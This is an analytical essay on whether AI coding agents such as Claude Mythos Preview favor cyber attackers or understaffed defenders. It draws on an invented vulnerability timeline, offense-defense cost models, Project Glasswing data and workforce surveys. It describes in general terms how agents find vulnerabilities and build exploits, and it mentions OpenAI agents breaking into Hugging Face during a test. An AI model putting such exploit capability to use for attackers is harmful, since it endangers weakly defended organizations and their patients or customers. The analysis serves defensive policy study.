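# Do AI coding agents help understaffed cyber defenders or low-skill attackers more?

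## Attackers, defenders and the work AI agents can take over

Defenders of computer systems look for flaws in software, decide which ones matter, fix them and install the fixes on affected machines, while attackers look for the same flaws in order to break in. Both kinds of work require skilled people, who are scarce on both sides, and many organizations that need defending have hardly any. An AI coding agent is a language model that reads and writes code, runs commands and works through many steps toward a goal with little human input. Such agents can now do part of the work of either side, which raises the question of whether they help understaffed defenders or low-skill attackers more.

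The answer depends a good deal on the stage of the work, so it helps to follow a single flaw from beginning to end.

### The life of one vulnerability

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its settings that an attacker can use. The one described here, including its dates and numbers, is invented for illustration.

In 2017 a volunteer adds a feature to a free software library that opens medical images. The new code uses a number from the image file without checking it. Writing the feature took ordinary programming skill, and nothing goes wrong, because real scanners don't produce files that would cause trouble. Over the next nine years, a large technology company and a small hospital both start using the library. The hospital doesn't know it uses the library, because it's part of a records program the hospital bought.

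Real flaws do go unnoticed for this long. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes one in FFmpeg, a video library that nearly every major video service relies on. It began as a harmless quirk in 2003 and became a vulnerability when programmers rearranged the code in 2010. Human reviewers and automated testing tools had missed it since then.

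On March 1, 2026, a security researcher reads the code, suspects that the unchecked number is a problem, and confirms the invented flaw by building a malformed image that crashes the program. This requires reading someone else's code and thinking of inputs its programmer never considered, which few people are good at.

The researcher writes to the library's maintainers on March 10. A maintainer then has to do triage, which means sorting reports or alerts to decide which are real and which come first. The maintainer reproduces the crash, checks whether an outsider could get such a file to the program, and decides how severe the problem is. A bug can be real and still not worth fixing, for instance if it sits in code that the program rarely reaches, so triage takes judgment about how people use the software as well as skill with code. In open-source projects, which publish their code for anyone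 to use, the person doing triage is often a volunteer. Meanwhile, the researcher follows the industry convention of withholding the details for 90 days, or until about 45 days after a patch appears if one comes sooner.

On April 6 the maintainers release a patch, a change to software that removes a vulnerability. The patch may be only two lines long, but it is hard to know the library well enough to be sure they break nothing else. On the same day the flaw receives a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), an entry in the public catalog of known vulnerabilities. Filling in the entry is close to clerical work.

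A patch protects a machine only once somebody installs it. The technology company has a list of everything it runs and a team that tests updates, and it installs this one on April 8. At the hospital, the maker of the records program first has to build the repaired library into its product. Then the hospital's only IT employee has to hear about the update, test it and find an hour when the wards can do without their records, so the hospital doesn't install it until June 5. These steps required knowing what runs where and having permission to switch it off, but not understanding the flaw.

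Criminals also read patches, comparing the new version with the old one to work out what the flaw was. They then need an exploit, which is working code or a procedure that makes use of the flaw. Building an exploit takes a different skill from finding the flaw, as the research group Epoch AI points out, and an attack needs both. Someone must also pick a victim and find a way from the first machine to the valuable ones. According to *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025), few of these steps worked reliably without a skilled person before advanced AI. The first attacks come on April 11. Once the US cybersecurity agency CISA has evidence of them, it adds the flaw to its KEV catalog, its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited.

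The dates give some quantities that matter later. Patch latency is the time from the release of a patch to its installation on an affected machine: two days at the technology company, 60 at the hospital. Time to exploit runs from the disclosure of a vulnerability to its first known use in an attack, here five days. The dangerous stretch is the exposure window, during which an exploit is in use and a given machine is still unpatched. If disclosure and patch come on the same day, then

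$$\text{exposure window} = \max(0,\ \text{patch latency} - \text{time to exploit}).$$

That leaves the hospital exposed for 55 days and the technology company for none. If the criminal had found the flaw independently and attacked on March 20, it would have been a zero-day, a vulnerability that attackers begin to use before a patch exists. Time to exploit would have been minus 17 days. Even the technology company would have been exposed for 19 days, and the hospital for 77.

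### One skill, two uses

The best-documented agent in this field is Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that the AI company Anthropic announced in April 2026. Carlini and colleagues used a simple setup to find flaws with it. They put a program and its source code on an isolated system and told the agent, in about a paragraph, to find a vulnerability. The agent reads the code, guesses where a flaw might be, runs the program to test the guess and repeats. It either finds nothing or writes a bug report with steps to reproduce the problem and a demonstration exploit. Many copies work in parallel on different files, starting with those the model ranked most likely to contain interesting bugs, and a final agent checks whether each report is real and important. A thousand such runs on OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, cost under $20,000 and produced several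 dozen findings, including a 27-year-old flaw that would let an outsider crash the machine.

Attackers can use the same loop. Repairing the flaw in the image library and exploiting it both require seeing the gap between what the code does and what its author meant it to do. Carlini and colleagues didn't train the model specifically for security work. General gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy made it better at both patching and exploiting. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) rests on a similar observation, that finding and exploiting vulnerabilities resembles ordinary software development. Murphy and Stone give a commercial reason to expect more such gains, since AI companies invest heavily in coding ability because it is profitable, whatever its effect on security. An attacker also needs only a laptop, not a laboratory or controlled material. On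 CyberGym, an academic test of vulnerability finding, language models' scores rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

The two uses can improve at different paces, though. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic compared with Mythos Preview, was much better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. When Carlini and colleagues had it attack flaws it had found in the Firefox browser, it produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Any advantage agents gave to repair was gone within a few months, at least on this test.

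A second and probably more important limit to the symmetry is that the two sides share the skill only where the work consists of code. In the National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), an expert panel observes that finding flaws, building exploits and deceiving people can readily be reduced to fewer, faster steps. Checking alerts, coordinating teams and maintaining systems can be shortened much less because they involve whole organizations. The panel therefore expects attackers to gain more in the near term, with a possible advantage for defenders later. Errors are also riskier for defenders, since a failed patch may take down a hospital's records system for the day, while a criminal whose exploit fails can usually try again.

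### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic did not put Mythos Preview on general sale. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain that the model's ability to turn flaws into the building blocks of exploits and join these into complete attacks worried them more than its ability to find complex flaws.

Selected defenders got the model early through Project Glasswing. Anthropic's launch statement of April 7, *Project Glasswing* (2026), named 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. The company also gave access to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software, and promised up to $100 million in usage credits. It wanted defenders to find and fix flaws before models of similar ability became common, which it expected to happen within six to 12 months of June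 (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

That June expansion brought in about 150 more organizations, some of them in water, power and healthcare. But Anthropic chose them largely for their reach, estimating that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. An attack on the invented hospital would affect far fewer. The hospital benefits from Glasswing if the makers of its software fix their products and someone installs the fixes.

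Access has widened since then. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) says that in August, business customers could use the successor model to scan their own code and suggest patches. They had no direct access to the model, and a person had to approve every patch. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says vetted security professionals can apply for one of three levels of access, while the models on general sale block most security work.

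As of December 2026, agents find flaws faster than many organizations can repair them. On November 2, Anthropic's public dashboard listed 37,966 candidate vulnerabilities that its models had found in open-source software. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of these. Anthropic had reported 5,087 of the candidates to maintainers, more than half of them without outside review, and maintainers had patched 629. Some of the gap exists because maintainers have had little time to patch the flaws reported recently, but Anthropic says human review is the step that limits the pace. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) notes that the year's CVEs passed 100,000 in November, that Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch what Mythos had found, and that a run of outages suggests hurried patches are breaking things. In October, Anthropic (2026) conceded that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber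 risk enough.

Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, objected in June that Anthropic withheld the details and asked for trust. That is a fair complaint, because the figures come from the firm that sells the model. Finding a flaw also does not mean that anyone will break in through it. The security firm VulnCheck, in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), credited 442 CVEs to Anthropic and found that attackers had used two of them.

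### A comparison of costs

The offense-defense balance, a term from military studies, is how much attackers must spend to succeed compared with what defenders must spend to stop them. The image library shows why computer security as a whole doesn't have a single balance, though the term can suggest that it does.

Suppose, again with illustrative prices, that the criminal's exploit costs $5,000 in labor and works against the hospital until June 5. To patch much sooner, the hospital would need another employee at $100,000 a year. The same exploit is worthless against the technology company, which patched three days before the attacks began. To attack that company, the criminal would need a new flaw and a way past the people watching the network, at a cost of perhaps $500,000. Installing one more patch costs the company $2,000 of staff time, since the team and the test machines are already in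 place. (The hospital's new employee would also handle hundreds of other patches, so this comparison makes the hospital's position look somewhat worse than it is.) The same flaw therefore favors the attacker at the hospital and the defender at the technology company, and most of the difference is due to staff. A large bank can bring in a thousand contractors when the reports pile up, but the hospital is what Murphy and Stone call a trailing-edge organization, one with old software, few security staff and slow patching.

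Lohn's *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) points out that people use "offense-defense balance" to mean different things, including the temptation to attack, the amount of damage and plain difficulty. Even with a settled definition, it argues, asking who is ahead is probably not very useful, because the task is to push the balance toward defense either way. That seems right about any single verdict, but it is a weaker objection to asking what agents make easier or harder for a particular kind of defender, since the answer bears on where a push would help. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* leaves open whether AI will favor attackers or defenders, and treats the outcome as depending partly on choices about who gets access to the models.

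### What can be measured

Attackers and defenders both need a lot of skilled people's time, so which side gains more from AI agents depends on things that can be counted, though with some difficulty.

One measure is how much scarce labor agents replace for defenders. It compares how many reports an analyst can triage, or how many patches a maintainer can write, with and without an agent, then weighs the difference against defenders' shortage of people.

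Answering the same question for attackers requires measuring uplift, which is how much more a person achieves with AI than the same kind of person achieves without it. Trials with human participants measure this directly, but tests of the agent alone are cheaper and much more common. Many use capture the flag (CTF) exercises, in which players break into prepared systems to retrieve hidden strings, or defend such systems. Others estimate a time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that an AI system can complete at a stated success rate. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compares attacking and defending agents by what they achieve within a given budget, which is closer to the balance as defined here than a score alone. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview for an exploit in the evening and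 had a working one by morning. This anecdote is striking, but engineers at an AI company are not representative of low-skill attackers.

Speeding up a step changes little if nobody was waiting for it, so we still need to find out which steps wait for people. In the invented case, an agent that halves the time the maintainers need to write their patch leaves the hospital's exposure window at 55 days, provided the criminal still starts from the patch. An agent that lets the criminal finish the exploit in one day instead of five lengthens the window to 59 days. Installing the patch faster would shorten the window, but installation has to wait for the hospital's one IT employee.

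## How scarce labor enters the offense-defense balance

Agents can add skilled labor to both sides at once. Suppose the criminal and the maintainers of the image library each get twice as much done. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) showed that two such gains usually don't cancel. Which side benefits depends on how much work both were already doing.

### More effort on both sides

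Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of cyberattacks covers the search for zero-days. A program contains a fixed number of flaws, N. The attacker puts in effort A and the defender effort D, measured so that one unit of effort finds one flaw on average. "The defender" means everyone who wants the program's flaws fixed, collectively. Once the defender finds a flaw, the attacker can no longer use it.

If the two sides search independently, the defender has found any particular flaw with probability D/N. Out of A discoveries, the attacker can then expect to keep

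$$E[\text{zero-days}] = A\left(1 - \frac{D}{N}\right)$$

as long as neither side's effort exceeds N. With 10 flaws, the case that Garfinkel and Dafoe plot, equal effort on both sides works out as follows.

| Effort on each side | Flaws the attacker finds | Share the defender also finds | Zero-days left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10% | 0.9 |
| 2 | 2 | 20% | 1.6 |
| 5 | 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 8 | 8 | 80% | 1.6 |
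| 10 | 10 | 100% | 0 |

If the attacker and defender each increase their search effort from one unit to two, the attacker's zero-days nearly double, but if each goes from five units to ten, the attacker is left with none. When both sides search only a little, they rarely find the same flaw, so the attacker can use nearly everything it finds. When both search a lot, the defender finds most of the flaws, and the attacker's extra effort mostly turns up ones the defender has already dealt with. A border wall works similarly. An invader can walk around half a wall, so the second half adds much more protection than the first.

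The effort an attacker needs follows the same pattern. To find one zero-day on average, the attacker needs about 1.1 units of effort when the defender puts in one unit, 2 when the defender puts in five, and 5 when the defender puts in eight. If the defender goes from eight units to nine, the attacker needs twice as much effort, or 10 units.

This result holds only if the number of flaws is finite. Programmers keep adding code, so defenders reach the part of the curve that favors them only if they find flaws faster than programmers create them, and it is unclear whether this ever happens in large programs. The pattern also doesn't hold in every kind of conflict. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect that in missile defense, more missiles on both sides would keep helping the attacker, because interceptors sometimes miss and can't form a solid wall around a ship.

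The model also assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. If attackers and defenders use similar tools, they may find the same flaws, which helps the defender. If equal effort turned up exactly the same flaws, the attacker would be left with nothing at any level of effort. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore called the short-run effect of automated flaw-finding ambiguous, because more effort could move both sides into the range that favors attackers, while more overlap would leave attackers with fewer usable flaws at every level of effort. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (Guo, Potter and colleagues, 2025) suggests that because AI output is partly random, attackers and defenders may find different flaws in the same program, which would leave attackers with plenty to use. Neither paper measured the overlap. Randomness probably matters less to a defender who can repeat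 the search a thousand times than to one who runs it once.

For the hospital, the most important assumption is that the defender invests at all. If D stays at one unit while the attacker's effort rises from one to ten, the expected number of zero-days rises from 0.9 to 9 without ever falling. Murphy and Stone raise this objection to applying the scaling argument to most organizations.

In the model, a flaw is also closed once the defender finds it, but a hospital is protected only after somebody installs the patch. If customers install only half of the patches in time, for example, each discovery by the defender does half as much good, and the formula becomes A(1 − 0.5 × D/N). With equal effort, the attacker has 3.75 usable flaws when each side spends five units and 5 when each spends ten. The number of usable flaws no longer falls as effort increases, so a software maker can find every flaw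 in its product while its slower customers become steadily easier to attack.

Project Glasswing offers a rough check among firms that do invest. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, compared the launch partners and IBM with technology firms, mostly Chinese, that Anthropic's terms exclude. Firms with access to the model more than doubled their vulnerability disclosures relative to the excluded firms. The share that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4% before the launch. Mosk concludes that the model helped defenders reach flaws before attackers did.

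The numbers also fit a more modest reading. The number of exploited vulnerabilities didn't change, so more than doubling disclosures would by itself cut the share exploited by more than half. Most of the extra finds may have been flaws that no attacker had discovered, as we'd expect in the early part of Garfinkel and Dafoe's curve. The data cover only the first months, so those fixes may still hinder attackers later.

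### When an attack pays

The scaling model takes each side's effort as given. How much effort a criminal actually puts in depends on what it earns. Let p be the chance that an attack succeeds, V the payoff if it does, and C the cost of trying. A criminal who cares only about money attacks if

$$p \times V > C.$$

Guo and colleagues derive the same condition in the form p > C/V.

Take an illustrative target with p = 2% and V = $20,000, so that an attempt brings in $400 on average. If each attempt takes $1,500 of skilled labor, the attacker loses an average of $1,100 per attempt, so the target is safe even though one attack in 50 would succeed. If an agent can make the same attempt for $50, the attacker earns an average of $350.

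The agent can also make money with a much lower success rate than the person. At this payoff, the person needs a success rate above 7.5%, while the agent needs only 0.25%. If both succeed 2% of the time, the minimum payoff drops from $75,000 for the person to $2,500 for the agent, which makes many small organizations that a skilled criminal would have ignored worth attacking.

Expensive labor also limited which attacks were practical. According to *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, attackers could either tailor attacks to a few valuable targets or aim generic ones at thousands. An agent could in principle tailor attacks to thousands of targets, for example by reading each victim's files to find what that victim would pay most to protect. That would raise V as well as lower C.

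The condition leaves out the risk of prison. Suppose each attempt carries a one-in-1,000 chance of arrest, and the criminal would pay $500,000 to avoid arrest (both figures are invented). The risk then adds $500 to the cost of every attempt, and the attack using the agent is no longer profitable. That $500 is a third of the labor bill for the skilled person but ten times the bill for the agent's user, so deterrence matters much more once labor is cheap.

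Murphy and Stone expect AI to weaken deterrence as well. Investigators identify attackers partly by the tools they reuse and the hours they work, and an agent can write new tools and work around the clock. But Lohn notes in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* that more attempts give defenders more chances to discover an attacker and trace the attacks to their source. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

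### Why weakly defended organizations were spared

This arithmetic helps explain why so many organizations have had poor security for years without a disaster. In a British government survey that Murphy and Stone cite, only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, and only 40% had adopted two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Murphy and Stone argue that most such organizations avoided disaster because weak targets far outnumbered the people able to attack them. A 2017 RAND study they cite found that turning a vulnerability into an exploit took about three weeks on average. People with that skill could often earn a comfortable living at a software company instead.

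Scarce attacker labor protected organizations even where an attack would have been profitable. Suppose a criminal has 2,000 working hours a year and each attempt takes 15 (both figures are illustrative). That leaves time for about 130 attempts, which the criminal will use on the best prospects. The next 10,000 organizations may all be profitable to attack (p × V > C), but they are left alone because the criminal has no time for them. Agents therefore weaken two protections, the cost of each attempt and the limit on how many attempts one person can make.

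From the organization's side, neglect may have been a sensible bet. Guo and colleagues also give a condition for defenders, but it assumes that an organization without defenses is certain to lose everything. A more realistic comparison asks how much a defense lowers the expected loss. Suppose the hospital stands to lose $1 million in a successful attack, and the $100,000 employee it lacks would cut the yearly chance of one from 2% to 1%. The employee would then save $10,000 a year, so the hospital doesn't hire. If agents push the risk up to 30%, and the employee would still halve it, the saving is $150,000 and hiring makes sense. (These figures are illustrative too, and count only the hospital's own losses. Patients whose records end up for sale bear costs that never enter its budget.)

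Organizations that wait for a wave of attacks before hiring may be too late, because many would then be looking for the same few security specialists, as Murphy and Stone point out. Having money doesn't ensure quick repairs either, as their account of the credit-reporting company Equifax shows. Years before its 2017 breach, an audit had recommended automated patching and an accurate inventory of systems. When a critical patch came out in March 2017, Equifax's staff began installing it at once but overlooked one old web application. Attackers got in on May 13, went unnoticed for 76 days, and took records on about 148 million Americans. Equifax had an IT department and an executive responsible for security, so its problem was less a shortage of staff than not knowing which systems it was running.

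The evidence that a shortage of skilled labor limited attacks is mostly indirect. Murphy and Stone infer the shortage from weak security and few damaging attacks. Restraint could explain the same facts, since criminals may avoid doing so much damage that governments come after them. Murphy and Stone reply that attackers can't predict damage well enough to stay below that level, and that restraint gets harder to coordinate as the number of attackers grows.

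A bigger difficulty, I think they would admit, is the WannaCry attack of 2017.

WannaCry spread by itself, so its makers did no extra work for each additional victim. It hit hundreds of thousands of computers and caused more than $4 billion in losses, but victims paid only about $250,000 in ransom. Breaking in with little labor is evidently not enough to make an attack profitable, because attackers also have to turn access into money. That is a separate skill, though agents may help with it too.

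### The defender's queue

Labor shortages affect defenders differently from attackers because a security team has to work through whatever arrives, while a criminal can skip any target that takes too long.

An illustrative team has 400 staff hours a week, and each fix takes 10 hours: two for triage, three for writing the patch, and five for testing, approval and installation. The team can complete 40 fixes a week, enough to keep up with the 35 reports it receives. An agent that writes patches ten times faster cuts writing from three hours to 0.3, and the whole job from 10 hours to 7.3. Capacity rises 37%, to about 55 fixes a week. Even if the agent wrote patches instantly, the team could complete only about 57, because the other steps would still take seven hours per fix.

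Meanwhile, agents elsewhere are finding flaws, which doubles reports to 70 a week. Although the team is more productive than ever, it is falling behind for the first time, and its backlog grows by about 15 reports a week, or nearly 800 in a year.

To keep up with 70 reports, the team would have to cut each job to 5.7 hours. Writing the patch already takes only 0.3 hours, so most of the savings must come from testing, approval and installation, for example by cutting those from five hours to 3.4. The team could also make fewer fixes. Triage of all 70 reports takes 140 hours, which leaves 260 hours, enough for 49 fixes at 5.3 hours each. The team can therefore keep up if at least 30% of the reports turn out not to need a fix. Agents that reliably recognize harmless reports could be more useful to this team than agents that write patches.

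Murphy and Stone similarly write that the speed of producing fixes isn't what holds back the security of most systems, and that many attacks succeed long after a fix exists. They see more promise in agents that keep an inventory of an organization's systems and identify flaws it can ignore because it has switched off the affected feature. Such an inventory might have revealed Equifax's forgotten application. But every organization's network is different, so staff have to set these tools up first, which temporarily puts a team that is already behind further behind.

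The Glasswing firms seem to have kept up with the surge in discoveries. Mosk found that they took no longer to fix reported flaws than before. This is evidence that more discoveries don't necessarily overwhelm defenders, at least at some of the richest companies in the world. The public records may understate the backlog, though, because they omit flaws that a firm has found but not yet disclosed. They also don't show when customers installed the vendor's fixes.

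Some of the work may have moved to other companies. Outside researchers who had searched only the Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch, and about two and a half times as many in other companies' code. Mosk interprets this as human researchers moving to code the model hadn't been used on. That is good for the code in the long run, but it also means more reports for companies that didn't get the model.

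### Does one success suffice?

A familiar saying in computer security holds that defenders must stop every attack, while attackers need to succeed only once. The National Academies panel and *Tipping the Scales* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, both start from some version of it. If no other factors mattered, being able to make attempts with little effort would be enough to give attackers the advantage.

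Lohn replies that an attacker usually has to get past many defenses in a single intrusion. The attacker may have to communicate with a machine without triggering the firewall, install software without alerting the antivirus program, and move data out without looking unusual. A mistake at any of these points can end the attack, so the defender needs to succeed only once within that intrusion.

A single calculation illustrates both claims. Suppose an intrusion takes eight steps and the defender has a 20% chance of catching each one, independently of the others. The attack succeeds with probability 0.8⁸, or about 17%. Ten such attempts would succeed at least once 84% of the time, which is the saying's point. Doubling the chance of detection at each step to 40% would cut a single attempt's chance of success tenfold, to 1.7%, and the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds to 16%.

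Cheap labor raises the standard that defenders must meet, however. With the earlier $20,000 payoff, a $1,500 attempt stops paying once the defender catches about 28% of steps. A $50 attempt stops paying only at about 53%. (All these numbers are illustrative, and real steps aren't independent, since an attacker who has fooled the monitoring once can probably fool it again.)

The reply has limits. Some flaws lead straight to the valuable data, as with the Heartbleed bug of 2014, which let outsiders read other people's private information from web servers. Detection also helps only if someone acts on it in time. If the alarm goes off at the hospital on Saturday night and its one IT employee sees it on Monday, catching the third step doesn't help. An agent that watches alerts and can cut off a suspicious machine might therefore do more for the hospital than one that finds flaws. Lohn adds that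 defenders can buy time by slowing dangerous actions, such as by holding large file transfers until a person approves them. The delays would inconvenience the hospital, and it would have to trust the agent not to disconnect a ward by mistake.

### What divides the published forecasts

In most published forecasts, attackers gain first and defenders may gain later. The forecasts differ more on why, and on what would have to happen before defenders gain.

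Guo and colleagues expect attackers to gain more in the short term. They list defensive abilities that also serve attackers. For example, a tool that configures systems automatically can help install malicious software. This overlap shows that both sides benefit, but not that attackers benefit more. Their argument depends more on two other reasons: attackers lose little when an attack fails, while a faulty patch can do a lot of damage, and patches take a long time to install. They wrote in 2025, when agents were much weaker, and they found no work on using AI to install patches. Better agents have since weakened the point about faulty patches more than the one about slow installation.

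Lennart Maschmeyer, a cybersecurity scholar at Georgia Tech, disputes the idea that attackers lose little when they fail. In the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* (2026), Maschmeyer argues that AI makes attacks more efficient but not necessarily more effective, because it is weak at the creativity and deception attackers depend on and strong at the pattern detection defenders depend on. Maschmeyer's main example is the break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents during a test. The agents carried out 17,600 actions in four days, and Hugging Face noticed them with the help of its own AI agents. Maschmeyer calls the detection almost instant, which is hard to reconcile with four days of activity, but thousands of clumsy actions do seem easier to notice than a few careful ones.

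The two positions assume different attackers. A spy who wants one ministry's files has to avoid alerting the ministry, while a criminal who wants anybody's money loses little when one target notices, because there are thousands of others. Low-skill attackers are usually more like the criminal, and Maschmeyer himself names small and medium-sized businesses as the most likely victims while defenders are slow to adopt AI.

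A different disagreement, over the cost of running the models, separates CNAS from Lohn. CNAS grants that AI has so far helped defenders on balance, but warns that the most capable systems need more and more computation. A defender has to cover everything it owns, while an attacker can concentrate on one part. If a thorough search costs $20,000 per program, a company with 1,000 programs faces a bill of $20 million, and an attacker who picks ten of them pays $200,000. (Again, the figures are illustrative.)

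Lohn considers a different part of the attack, when attackers are already inside a network. They have to run their models on the victim's machines or send data back and forth, and either may give them away. Defenders can install as much computing power as they can afford. That advantage disappears when attackers study open-source code on their own computers, so it doesn't address the concern about searching for flaws. Sharing the cost of a search does more to address it. If 5,000 companies use the same program, one search serves all of them at $4 each. CNAS's concern is thus strongest for software that only one organization uses, because nobody else has a reason to check it.

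The National Academies panel expects attackers to gain first because so much defensive work is hard to speed up. CSET, the Georgetown University center where Lohn works, thinks defenders could gain more than attackers if AI can reliably do the tasks that now overwhelm them and let them keep pace with faster discoveries, but it says this is far from guaranteed. The two views differ mainly on whether the slow part of defense stays slow. In the queue example, the panel's forecast corresponds to testing, approval and installation still taking five hours, and CSET's hopeful case corresponds to the team trusting an agent with much of that work.

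Even the optimistic forecasts depend on defenders acting. The National Academies panel says defenders' long-term advantage depends on sustained investment and coordination, and Maschmeyer says it depends on wide adoption. Lohn, the most optimistic about small organizations, argues that if expert-level AI became widely available, they could protect themselves as well as large companies do, and might be harder to attack because they have fewer systems to protect. Murphy and Stone doubt that organizations that have put off basic security for years will make the effort before something goes wrong.

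These last two views conflict only if each organization has to deploy the technology itself. A supplier that runs the software in its own data center can install patches without waiting for the customer, and Murphy and Stone note that such services get fixes faster than software that customers run themselves. A hospital that rents its records system this way could benefit from its supplier's agents without hiring anyone, while one that keeps its old system on site would still need someone to install the patches.

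## How short of staff defenders are, and how far agents fill the gap

The invented hospital has one IT employee and no security specialists. Suppose a researcher asks that employee how many specialists the hospital needs, and the employee says three (another illustrative number). The hospital can't afford to hire them, so it hasn't advertised any jobs. It is three people short if researchers count the specialists it says it needs, but not short at all if they count advertised jobs.

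People use "cybersecurity labor shortage" for four different problems: managers say they need more staff, advertised jobs stay empty, existing staff lack skills, and teams lack money to hire. Agents help with some of these more than others. An agent can do some of a missing analyst's work, but it is less obviously useful to a team that can't judge its output or has nobody free to set it up.

### What the surveys count

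The best-known estimate of the shortage comes from ISC2, a nonprofit that certifies security professionals. In 2024 it estimated that the world needed 10.2 million security workers and had 5.5 million, according to Security Management's *Mind the Gaps*. ISC2 put the gap at 4.8 million, slightly more than the difference between these rounded figures.

ISC2 calculated this number by asking security professionals how many colleagues their organizations would need to secure themselves properly, then subtracting the number actually working. The gap can include jobs that employers have not advertised or have no money for, so filling every advertised job would not necessarily close it.

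The estimate also depends heavily on opinion. Between 2023 and 2024, the stated need for workers rose about 7%, from 9.5 million to 10.2 million. Security Management's *Cyber Practitioners Look to Become More Strategic, Build Non-Technical Skill Sets* (2024) reports that the workforce grew by only 0.1%, after growing 8.7% the year before. The gap therefore grew by 19%, almost entirely because respondents thought they needed more people. They may have been right, since attacks were increasing, but employers had not tried to fill most of the gap.

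ISC2 dropped the estimate the next year, explaining in *Cybersecurity Professionals Navigate Evolving Workplaces While Seizing New Opportunities* (2025) that respondents now considered critical skills more important than additional staff. The study surveyed 16,029 people. The share reporting critical or significant skills needs had risen from 44% to 59% in a year, and AI was the skill respondents most often lacked.

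In 2025, 63% of respondents to an ISC2 study reported staff shortages, down from 68%, according to slides ISC2 presented in *Shaping the Future of the Cyber Workforce in the Age of AI* (2026), a webinar run by NIST, the US standards agency. ISC2 doesn't appear to have published a 2026 edition of the study as of early December.

A smaller 2026 survey of 947 people by the SANS Institute, a security training company, and GIAC, its certification arm, asked whether the bigger problem was not having the right staff or not having enough. SANS's *The Cybersecurity Talent Shortage Narrative Is Wrong* (2026) reports that 60% chose not having the right staff, up from 52% in 2025. This doesn't show that teams have enough people, because respondents had to choose one problem. The share choosing "not enough staff" would fall if skills got worse while understaffing stayed the same.

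The two problems are also hard to separate. In the same survey, 60% named lack of time because of workload as the greatest barrier to training. A team that is too busy to train would probably become more skilled if it had more help. SANS concludes that employers should stop counting open positions and invest in the skills of existing staff. The advice is sensible, but SANS sells training and so has an interest in giving it. ISC2 has a similar interest.

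A survey by ISACA, a professional association for people in IT security and auditing, found that 65% of security teams had unfilled positions and 55% were understaffed (ISACA, 2025). The understaffed share was 61% in 2024, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Two-Thirds of Organizations Have Unfilled Cybersecurity Positions*, which also reports that 38% of respondents needed three to six months to fill even an entry-level job. Employers could evidently do more to ease the shortage. Only 29% were retraining staff from outside security, down from 41%, although almost half of respondents said that most of their current team had entered the field that way.

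Tight budgets explain part of the staff shortage. In ISC2's 2024 study, lack of budget replaced lack of talent as the most common explanation for shortages. ISC2 (2025) found that 33% of respondents said their organizations lacked the resources to staff their teams adequately, and 29% said their organizations couldn't afford people with the skills they needed. More graduates wouldn't help these employers unless wages fell.

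All of these surveys mostly reach people who already work in security. This weakness matters for the hospital because an organization with no security staff has hardly anyone to answer the questions. The surveys also leave out the unpaid volunteers who maintain much open-source software. ISC2 found security layoffs at 17% of organizations with fewer than 100 employees, against 32% of those with 10,000 or more, but the lower rate doesn't mean that small organizations are better staffed. ISC2 explains that they have always struggled to hire and keep security staff, so they have fewer people to cut.

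### Fewer jobs on offer

Employers in the United States are advertising fewer cybersecurity jobs, although one might expect more if defenders need millions more people. *Cybersecurity Jobs Report, 2026 through September* (2026), from the staffing and workforce data firm CyberSN, counts postings over the same nine months of each year.

| January to September | US cybersecurity postings |
|---|---|
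| 2023 | 273,498 |
| 2024 | 244,911 |
| 2025 | 320,210 |
| 2026 | 235,786 |

CyberSN's count of job postings for 2026 is 26.4% below its 2025 count, but only about 4% below its 2024 count. Zorz (2026) points out in *The cyber talent shortage?* that 2025 was an unusual year. Employers added many postings and then removed them. CyberSN counts advertisements rather than people hired, so a job that stays open for months counts the same as one filled in a week.

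The mix of jobs advertised has changed more steadily. CyberSN's shares imply that between 2023 and 2026, postings for people who run and monitor defenses fell by about 24%, while postings in governance, risk and compliance rose by more than a third. Compliance staff track an organization's risks and answer to auditors and regulators. Zorz attributes much of the increase to lawyers who specialize in privacy and cybersecurity. Hiring such a lawyer helps a hospital prepare for a lawsuit but doesn't help it install patches faster.

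Other counts differ from CyberSN's, sometimes for the same months. ClearanceJobs (2026), citing a newspaper report, reported that security postings were up 11% in the first quarter of 2026, when CyberSN recorded fewer than a year earlier. Cisco's *Spotlight report* (2026), produced with a group of companies, the AI Workforce Consortium, used Indeed data for the G7 countries and found 9.5% more postings from October 2025 to March 2026 than in the same months a year earlier. The counts cover different periods and countries, and presumably define a security job differently. A one-quarter drop in one database is therefore weak evidence that employers everywhere need fewer defenders.

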